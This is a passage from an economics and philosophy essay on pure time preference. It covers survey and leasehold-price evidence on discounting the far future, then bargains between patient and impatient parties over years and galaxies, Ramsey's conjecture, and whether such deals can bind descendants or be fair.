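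Lloyd argues that these answers are compatible. Two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one, and people who spread 300 lives over three generations may care about equality as well as nearness. He concludes that Frederick's results on balance support the claim that most people discount. Frederick was more doubtful, because offering a choice between fewer lives now and more lives later may itself suggest that later lives should count for less, and respondents may not believe that the later lives will be saved.

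Answers to the same question about a single century range from no discount to 3.8 per cent a year, depending on who asks and how. People who have never thought about the matter may form a rate only when asked.

Experiments with people's own money do not reliably show how patient they are about lives or public policy. Cropper and colleagues found that respondents who always took $10,000 today over a larger sum later also discounted lives more steeply. But Lloyd cites a later study in which people who were less patient with money were more patient about public policy, and another that found no connection between patience with money and support for policies that benefit the future.

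### What long leases cost

House prices can be used to estimate how much people value the far future without asking them hypothetical questions. In Britain and Singapore, home buyers get either a freehold, which lasts for ever, or a leasehold, which is paid for in advance and lasts between 99 and 999 years. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) compares the prices of similar homes of both kinds. A 100-year lease and a freehold give the same use of a home for the first century, so the difference in price is what buyers pay today for everything after that.

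If rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount them at a rate r, the share of a freehold's price that comes from after year T is e^(-(r − g)T). With a discount rate of 6.5 per cent and rents growing by 0.7 per cent a year, only 0.3 per cent of the price would come from after the first century. Giglio and colleagues found that 100-year leases sell for over 10 per cent less than freeholds, and inferred that buyers discount rents a century away at less than 2.6 per cent a year.

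The 2.6 per cent rate includes growth and risk as well as pure time preference (δ). If it were all pure time preference, the horizon would be about 390 years. On the median answers of the economists in Drupp's survey, with growth at 1.6 per cent and η at 1, growth accounts for 1.6 points, which leaves 1 point for δ. Rents are also risky, so buyers want a higher return on a house than on a safe investment. If the extra return is 1 point, nothing is left for δ. Uncertainty about growth has the opposite effect, because it leads people to save more, which lowers interest rates. Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate that this effect averages about 1 point worldwide. If it applies here and the return for risk is small, δ could be as high as 2 per cent. The same prices are therefore consistent with a horizon of 500 years and with no horizon at all.

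In *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues find that the discount rate on housing falls as payoffs get further away, reaching 2.6 per cent for those beyond 100 years. A buyer whose δ never changes would pay the same prices if the extra return for risk also shrinks as payoffs get further away. The falling rate therefore need not reflect declining impatience, although it resembles the pattern in the life-saving polls.

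House buyers may also pay more for a long lease without caring about the next century. Somebody who plans to sell in ten years pays more because the next buyer will, and the next buyer has the same reason. Successive owners who each look only ten years ahead can therefore pay a lot for the right to a house in 2200.

Even 999-year leases reveal little about how buyers value the more distant future. If the share of a house's price that comes from after year T falls tenfold with every century added to T, everything after year 999 makes up about one ten-billionth of the price. On a £300,000 house, that is a few thousandths of a penny, which no comparison of sale prices could detect.

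### Beyond a few centuries

Recent psychological research on concern for later generations mostly measures attitudes, not discount rates. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) developed a way to identify people who express equal concern for different generations. Those people are more likely to endorse altruism and utilitarianism, and they care more about their own future and how others will remember them. This helps to show who is likely to be patient, but expressing equal concern requires no sacrifice and doesn't imply a particular discount rate. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* considers the possibility that people's bias towards the present extends to other people's suffering, because helping future people means helping strangers who may not exist yet.

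*Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, an informal survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, covered a longer period than the academic polls. Its author first asked strangers in coffee shops about their values, but thought asking them about discount rates would be meaningless. From these conversations, the author got the impression that a century feels closer than 500 years because people can imagine their grandchildren being alive in a century. The survey therefore asked whether it is better to save one person now or some number of people 500 years from now, with the number rising from one to a million. Older respondents gave the future much less weight, as older respondents also did in the polls by Cropper and colleagues.

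Somebody who would save one person now rather than a million in 500 years has an average rate of pure time preference of at least 2.8 per cent and, if the rate is constant, a horizon of no more than about 360 years. Somebody who would save the million could have no horizon at all, or could have a constant rate of 2 per cent and a horizon of 500 years, so this choice doesn't distinguish patient people from moderately impatient ones.

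The difficulty is worse at low rates. A person who discounts at 0.1 per cent a year considers 100 lives today equal to about 111 lives a century from now, while a person who does not discount considers them equal to 100. A poll could not distinguish these two people if a change of wording moves its answer from 100 to 324, even though the first has a horizon of 10,000 years and the second has no horizon.

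Nobody has observed people making real choices whose effects arrive in a million years, and hypothetical choices at that distance may mean very little. Still, asking people how many lives a million years from now would be worth one life today would be more informative than any number of questions about the next century. A person who discounts at a constant 0.1 per cent a year has to answer 10⁴³⁴. Someone who answers "a trillion" either has a rate that falls with distance or discounts at a constant rate of about 0.003 per cent, which puts their horizon some 360,000 years away.

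## Trade between patient and impatient parties

People's rates of pure time preference differ so much that some could gain by trading resources across time. Impatient parties could take more of what becomes available soon, and patient parties could take nearly everything that comes later, so that each gives up what they value least.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, lists differing rates of pure time preference among the reasons people might still trade in a technologically advanced society. Many investors now trade because they disagree about what will happen, and very capable AI advisers could settle most of those disagreements. They couldn't settle differences in values, such as how much it matters whether a benefit comes now or later. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a trade over distance. If most people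 wanted a utopia of a familiar kind and a minority wanted as much total wellbeing as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly all they wanted.

Trade probably offers much less to two parties that both have linear values and do not discount than to parties with different discount rates. Parties that do not discount want every resource at every date. If each also has its own ideal use for a star, a star that they share is worth no more to either than the half they already had. The exception is a use that serves both, such as a society that is both blissful and wise, which could satisfy people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom. Parties with different discount rates can gain from trade even without such a shared use.

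### Dividing the years

Suppose the same quantity of resources becomes available every year for ten billion years. Anna and Ben each own half of every year's supply, and each represents a group whose values never change. Both have linear values, but Anna discounts the future at 2 per cent a year and Ben does not discount it.

Without trade, Anna and Ben each get half of their maximum. Suppose Ben gives Anna his half of the first 350 years, and she gives him her half of everything after that. Anna then gets 1 − e^(-0.02 × 350), or 99.9 per cent, of her maximum. Ben misses 350 years out of ten billion, which is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ of his maximum. He gives up 175 years' worth of the full supply and receives nearly five billion years' worth. Both get almost twice as much as they would without trade.

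Many other dates would also leave both better off. Anna gains if she gets at least the first 35 years, and Ben gains if she gets less than the first five billion. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the deal with the largest product of their gains. Under that rule, Anna gets the first 956 years, and Ben loses about a ten-millionth of his maximum.

The break between the two periods is sharp because neither party minds having nothing in some years, though most people would. Suppose instead that each doubling of the resources someone has in a year adds the same amount to their wellbeing in that year. A division is efficient if no other division would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Every efficient division maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' discounted wellbeing, for some weights w_A and w_B.

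Let c_A and c_B be the amounts that Anna and Ben have in year t. One more unit for Anna adds w_A × e^(-δ_A t)/c_A to the weighted sum, and one more for Ben adds w_B × e^(-δ_B t)/c_B. If these two amounts differed, moving resources from one person to the other would raise the sum. They must therefore be equal, which gives:

c_A/c_B = (w_A/w_B) × e^(-(δ_A − δ_B)t)

The formula does not depend on the total supply, so it also holds while settlers are expanding. If Ben discounts at 0.01 per cent a year and the weights are equal, he and Anna start with equal shares, and her share falls to 1 per cent after about 230 years.

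Equal ownership leads to a different division than equal weights. With this kind of diminishing return, people who can trade freely spend a fraction of their wealth each year equal to their own discount rate. So if Anna and Ben each own half of every year's supply, she starts by using 200 times as much as he does.

| Year | Anna's share, equal weights | Anna's share, equal ownership |
|---|---|---|
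| 0 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 12% | 96% |
| 230 | 1% | 67% |
| 500 | 0.005% | 1% |

With equal ownership, trade leaves Anna as well off, by her own values, as if she had 97 per cent of the supply for ever, and Ben as well off, by his, as if he had 92 per cent. Diminishing returns make the gains from trade slightly smaller than with linear values, but both are still far better off than if each kept half of every year's supply.

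Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) prove in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that a larger group sharing resources efficiently in this way behaves like a single person whose discount rate is a weighted average of its members' rates. Members who more easily tolerate swings in their consumption get more weight. Under the diminishing returns assumed here, each member's weight is proportional to their consumption. With equal ownership, Anna and Ben's joint rate therefore starts at 1.99 per cent and falls to about 0.03 per cent after 500 years.

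Gollier and Zeckhauser find that the group's rate always falls over time if people tolerate swings in consumption better as they grow richer, as economists usually assume. *Discounting under disagreement* studies a group that shares a single resource and finds that in the long run the group's rate equals that of its most patient member. The group should therefore discount a project that pays off in 20 years at nearly Anna's rate, since she will consume most of the proceeds, and one that pays off in 1,000 years at nearly Ben's.

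### Why markets drift the same way

Anna and Ben could reach a similar result without negotiating, by saving and borrowing at the market interest rate. Ramsey described this process at the end of his 1928 paper, imagining families that live forever and discount at different rates. A family whose rate is below the interest rate saves, and its spending grows. A family whose rate is above the interest rate uses up its capital and then borrows, until it has only enough left after interest to survive. The economy settles only when both processes have finished, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

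Ramsey's thrifty families form a whole class because they stop saving once they reach bliss, the ceiling on their utility, so several families with different discount rates can be content at once. Without a ceiling, the most patient family keeps saving as long as the interest rate is above its own discount rate. This pushes the interest rate down to that discount rate, which is too low for anyone else to want to save, and eventually one family owns everything. Economists call this Ramsey's conjecture. Drugeon and Wigniolle (2018), in *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents*, credit Truman Bewley with a rigorous proof in 1982.

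Robert Becker had already shown in 1980 that if nobody can borrow, there is a steady state in which the most patient household still owns all the capital. The others live on their wages, because no lender can claim their future earnings. Mitra and Sorger proved in 2013 that an economy that starts elsewhere must end up in this state if time runs continuously, as in Ramsey's paper. In models that move in yearly steps it need not, and Becker, Dubey and Mitra constructed an equilibrium in which the capital never settles with the most patient household. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* reviews the extra conditions that economists have used to rule out such cases, including the condition that a larger stock of capital always earns a larger total income.

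Wealth shifts to patient parties quickly by cosmic standards. Suppose a group that discounts at 0.01 per cent a year owns a millionth of all wealth, and everyone else discounts at 2 per cent. If people spend a fraction of their wealth each year equal to their discount rate, the patient group's wealth grows 1.99 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. The group owns half of all wealth after about 700 years and 99 per cent after about 930.

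#### What else decides who ends up with the wealth

A person's long-run discount rate may be a poor guide to how much they save. Drugeon and Wigniolle study quasi-hyperbolic discounters, who discount at a constant rate and also apply a one-off penalty to everything after the present. One person still ends up with all the wealth, but who it is depends on both the rate and the penalty. In their simplest model, someone who discounts at 1 per cent a year and also gives all later wellbeing half weight spends about 2 per cent of their wealth each year. Someone who discounts at 1.5 per cent with no penalty spends 1.5 per cent, and eventually owns everything despite being less patient about distant dates. In another version of the model, a change in the productivity of capital can change who ends up with the wealth.

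Temptation can stop all wealth from ending up with the most patient people. Drugeon and Wigniolle (2017), in *On impatience, temptation and Ramsey's conjecture*, assume that resisting the temptation to spend lowers people's utility, and find that several people commonly keep some wealth in the long run.

Accurate beliefs matter too. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove that when traders can insure against or bet on every possible event, only their discount rates and beliefs determine who survives, regardless of their taste for risk. *The Market Organism* (2006) combines the two factors in a survival index, roughly minus the discount rate minus a measure of how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Traders whose index is below the highest vanish, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero.

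Suppose two traders can bet each year on a fair coin. One discounts at 2 per cent and knows the coin is fair. The other discounts at 1 per cent and believes it lands heads 55 per cent of the time. This mistake has the same effect on the second trader's survival as adding half a percentage point to their discount rate. Their survival index is therefore about −0.015, compared with −0.02 for the first trader, whose share of consumption shrinks towards zero. The patient trader would lose this advantage only by putting the chance of heads at 57 per cent or more.

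Blume and Easley assume that total resources never exceed a fixed amount, and they warn that the result may fail if resources grow too quickly. For the usual forms of diminishing returns, growth in proportion to the cube of time is slow enough, because the gap between two traders' weights widens exponentially. Blume and Easley also find that the result may fail when markets are incomplete, so that people cannot trade against some events.

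Wages currently slow the shift of wealth toward patient savers. As long as capital needs workers, each extra machine is worth less than the last and raises the wages of the people who operate it. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) argues that this correction will end once AI and robots can do all the work. Income would then come almost entirely from capital, and nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs, and among them to those who save most and invest for the long run. In a note introducing the essay, Patel writes of the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors "controlling all the galaxies".

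*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to their essay, objects that capital income can grow without limit relative to wages only if the return on capital always exceeds depreciation plus the reward savers require for waiting. That condition is hard to meet in an ordinary economy. But people with a rate of pure time preference near zero require almost no reward for waiting, so their fortunes could keep growing long after everyone else had stopped saving.

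A fortune also has to last after its owners die. Ramsey assumed that no later generation would selfishly spend the savings of an earlier one, and that no war or earthquake would destroy those savings. He admitted that such disasters were the most serious factor he had neglected. In the example, the patient group's total wealth still grows relative to everybody else's unless spendthrift heirs, confiscation or disaster remove about 45 per cent of it in each 30-year generation.

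### What patient buyers can pay

A small patient minority could try to trade for the far future now instead of waiting seven centuries for the market. It can offer only its own share of the near future in return. Suppose it owns a fraction m of every year's supply, and a majority with linear values and a 2 per cent discount rate owns the rest. Without trade, the majority gets 1 − m of its maximum value. If the minority gives up its share of the first T years in exchange for everything afterwards, the majority gets 1 − e^(-0.02T) of that maximum. The majority gains from the trade whenever e^(-0.02T) is less than m.

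The minority pays very little, but what it buys is also worth very little. A minority with 1 per cent of the supply could buy everything after year 230, and one with a millionth could buy everything after year 691.

These dates assume that the patient minority acts as a single buyer and gets the best terms the majority will accept. If many patient buyers compete, they will bid up the price until they are spending everything they can offer. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the minority's share of the near future is worth 50 × m years of the present supply. The majority's later resources amount to about ten billion × (1 − m) years of supply, each worth e^(-0.02T) years of the present supply at the market price. Setting the two values equal gives T, the date at which the patient buyers take over.

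| Patient minority's share | Takeover with one buyer | Takeover with competing buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Year 115 | Year 1,070 |
| 1% | Year 230 | Year 1,190 |
| One part in a million | Year 691 | Year 1,650 |
| One part in eight billion | Year 1,140 | Year 2,100 |

The last row describes one person with an average share of the world's present resources. Competition postpones the takeover by about 950 years, so the buyers together lose less than a ten-millionth of the whole supply. The sellers gain little from this, since they were already getting nearly everything they wanted.

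The buyers compete mainly with one another. They divide the majority's later resources in proportion to what each can offer, so a group with 2 per cent of the near-term supply ends up with twice as much of the far future as a group with 1 per cent. Forethought expects little gain from trade between two such groups if they have linear values and different ideals. A patient group therefore has a strong reason to be rich when the bargaining begins.

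These prices also depend on the sellers having linear values. Impatient people with satiable values who already have all they can use this century would gain almost nothing from the minority's share of this century's resources. They would also lose almost nothing by selling distant galaxies, so they might accept a small payment in something they still want, such as protection against disasters.

Forethought notes that the date of a bargain matters for people whose wants are only partly satiable. If everyone bargained now, such people might be content with the ordinary goods they want most urgently. Once they were very rich, they would already have those goods, and each further unit of resources would bring the same gain as the last, so satisfying them would take far more resources. Impatience limits this problem. However rich Anna becomes, she gets 99.9 per cent of her maximum from the 350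 years that follow her bargain, whenever she makes it.

Bargaining power also depends on what happens if the parties reach no agreement. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021), people with different discount rates independently fund something they all value. In the simplest cases, the more patient funders spend nothing early and the less patient spend nothing later, which gives the less patient a first-mover advantage. For example, if Anna and Ben both cared about the same nature reserve, she could spend her whole budget on it in the early years and rely on him to maintain it afterwards. She would need a deal less than she does when they want different things.

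Anna could also threaten to ruin the far future unless Ben gave her more resources, and by her own values she would lose almost nothing by carrying out the threat. Forethought warns that even a few executed threats could destroy much of the value of a future in which many groups bargain. But Anna could gain little from a threat because her demand is bounded. She cares only about near-term resources, and the ordinary bargain already gives her 99.9 per cent of her maximum. Threats between two patient parties with linear values are more dangerous, because each could gain the whole future.

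### Whether early resources are the seed of later ones

In the simple models, the supply arrives every year whatever anyone does. In reality, somebody has to build the ships, and if Anna uses up everything for 350 years, there may be no expansion for Ben to own.

Ben would lose very little from delay alone, since on Ord's figures a pause of 350 years would lose only about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the reachable galaxies. He has much more to lose from a catastrophe during the pause. If humanity faces an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year until it has settled other stars, a further 350 years on one planet would reduce its chance of ever settling them by about 30 per cent, which for Ben is four million times as bad as losing those galaxies.

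Ben therefore needs to keep enough of the early supply to send the first ships. The launches in Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme would take at most about two millionths of the sun's output over 350 years. Building the collectors and launchers would take more, but the contract could reserve that too. Ben would also want a say in safety during Anna's years, since she has little reason to take precautions that mainly protect people living after her horizon.

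Anna and Ben may agree about investment at first. Trammell and Patel describe an automated economy in which machines build more machines, so capital can grow without extra workers. If such an economy doubled every year, Anna would also want to reinvest everything, because a unit left to grow would be worth more to her than a unit used today. With linear values, she would keep reinvesting until the return fell to 2 per cent. Once the speed of light, rather than a shortage of machines, limits the pace of settlement, extra investment brings almost no return, and Ben loses little if she stops. They disagree only while the return is positive but below 2 per cent. Ben then has to keep some of the early supply or pay Anna to continue investing.

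### Whether a sale can bind descendants

Anna receives her share first and Ben receives his later, so Ben carries the risk that she will break the deal. If he would then get nothing, how reliable the deal must be depends on how much of the supply he already owns. If he owns half, he should accept only if the deal is more than 50 per cent likely to hold. A patient minority that owns a millionth should accept at any chance much better than one in a million.

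Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that everybody can commit to a plan at the start. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI might make such commitment realistic by enabling "iron-clad contracts", so the parties wouldn't need to trust each other. The sellers' descendants could still object to an unbreakable contract, because they never agreed to it and discount from their own present.

Ramsey's and Becker's models differ partly in what an impatient family can sell. In Ramsey's, lenders can claim all the family's future earnings beyond what it needs to stay alive. In Becker's, a family can spend all that it owns but can't pledge its later wages, so its descendants inherit nothing but keep what they earn. Many people would find Becker's rule fairer. But it protects descendants only while their work is worth something, and after the full automation that Trammell and Patel expect, people without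 capital would have almost no income.

Descendants who start with no property can sometimes acquire it. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model a growing population in which newcomers arrive without property and existing people don't take them into account. When machines can substitute for workers, the economy settles into a state where either the most patient people own all the capital, as Ramsey conjectured, or less patient people also keep some. The second outcome probably occurs because newcomers keep diluting the patient owners' share, so the return on capital stays high enough for others to find saving worthwhile. Newcomers can save only if they have some income.

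If large numbers of people own nothing, they also have a strong reason to overturn the sale. Suppose Anna's group always discounts at 2 per cent from the current date. In year 350 it will value the next 350 years as much as it valued the first 350. By then it will have no payment left to lose, and it may still have most of the votes and weapons. Forethought points out that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that only a minority values. A majority that regretted its ancestors' bargain could likewise use its power against the patient buyers.

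Dividing the galaxies would be easier to enforce than dividing the years. In Forethought's example, the impatient group keeps the Milky Way for ever and the patient group takes the rest, giving up about one galaxy in 20 billion. Andromeda is so far away that even a generation that discounted at 0.1 per cent a year would not care about anything it could expect to get from there, so it would have no reason to make the journey and would gain nothing by breaking the deal.

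This division also gives every later generation at home as much as it could use, since their claims would stop at the edge of the Milky Way. But the same conflict would begin again in each of the other galaxies if the settlers' own descendants became impatient.

### Whether it is fair to leave the impatient with nothing

Suppose Anna is one immortal person, not a group. In year 500 she has 1 per cent of the supply, and her share is still falling. She can hardly call the deal unfair, since she chose it knowing what would happen and had nearly everything for centuries. Millner and Heal's example of twins, one of whom spends her inheritance while the other saves, suggests that most people would let Anna live with the result.

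Efficient divisions can be harsher. In one of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, two people each need a minimum to survive and value anything above it linearly. Every efficient division keeps the patient person at the minimum while the impatient one gets the surplus, and then they swap places permanently. Such a division best satisfies the preferences the two have at the start, but it keeps the impatient person at the survival minimum for nearly all of time.

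Whether others should prevent this depends partly on whether impatience is a mistake. Ramsey thought discounting came from weakness of the imagination. If so, Ben profits from Anna's failure to picture her own future, as a lender might from a borrower who does not understand compound interest.

When two traders bet because they disagree about the facts, at least one must be wrong, and free trade can ruin people who believed that every trade was good for them. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to compare market rules when traders hold different beliefs, and describes circumstances that favour restrictions such as borrowing limits. The argument applies only in part to trade between patient and impatient parties. Anna may be right about every fact and still prefer to have her resources early, so a limit on what she can sell needs a different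 defence.

The strongest available defence of restricting the trade rests on the claims of later people, and Anna would lose little by protecting them. Everything after year 350 is worth less than 0.1 per cent of her maximum, so a rule that stopped her from selling a hundredth of it would lose her less than 0.001 per cent. The rule would have to forbid the sale outright, because she would gladly sell that hundredth too for a little more now. Ben would bear most of the loss, since he would give up 1 per cent of nearly everything he values.

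How much Ben should pay depends on which protection people choose. Trammell and Patel favour a global, highly progressive tax on capital, which they think is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme after full automation, unless the rich become far more generous. In the earlier example, patient wealth grows 1.99 percentage points a year faster than other wealth, so a yearly tax of about 2 per cent on patient fortunes would keep everyone's shares roughly constant. But it would stop the patient group from ever owning more than its original share of the far future, which might be a millionth. If the patient group instead left one galaxy to the impatient and their descendants, it would give up one part in 20 billion of what it could otherwise have.
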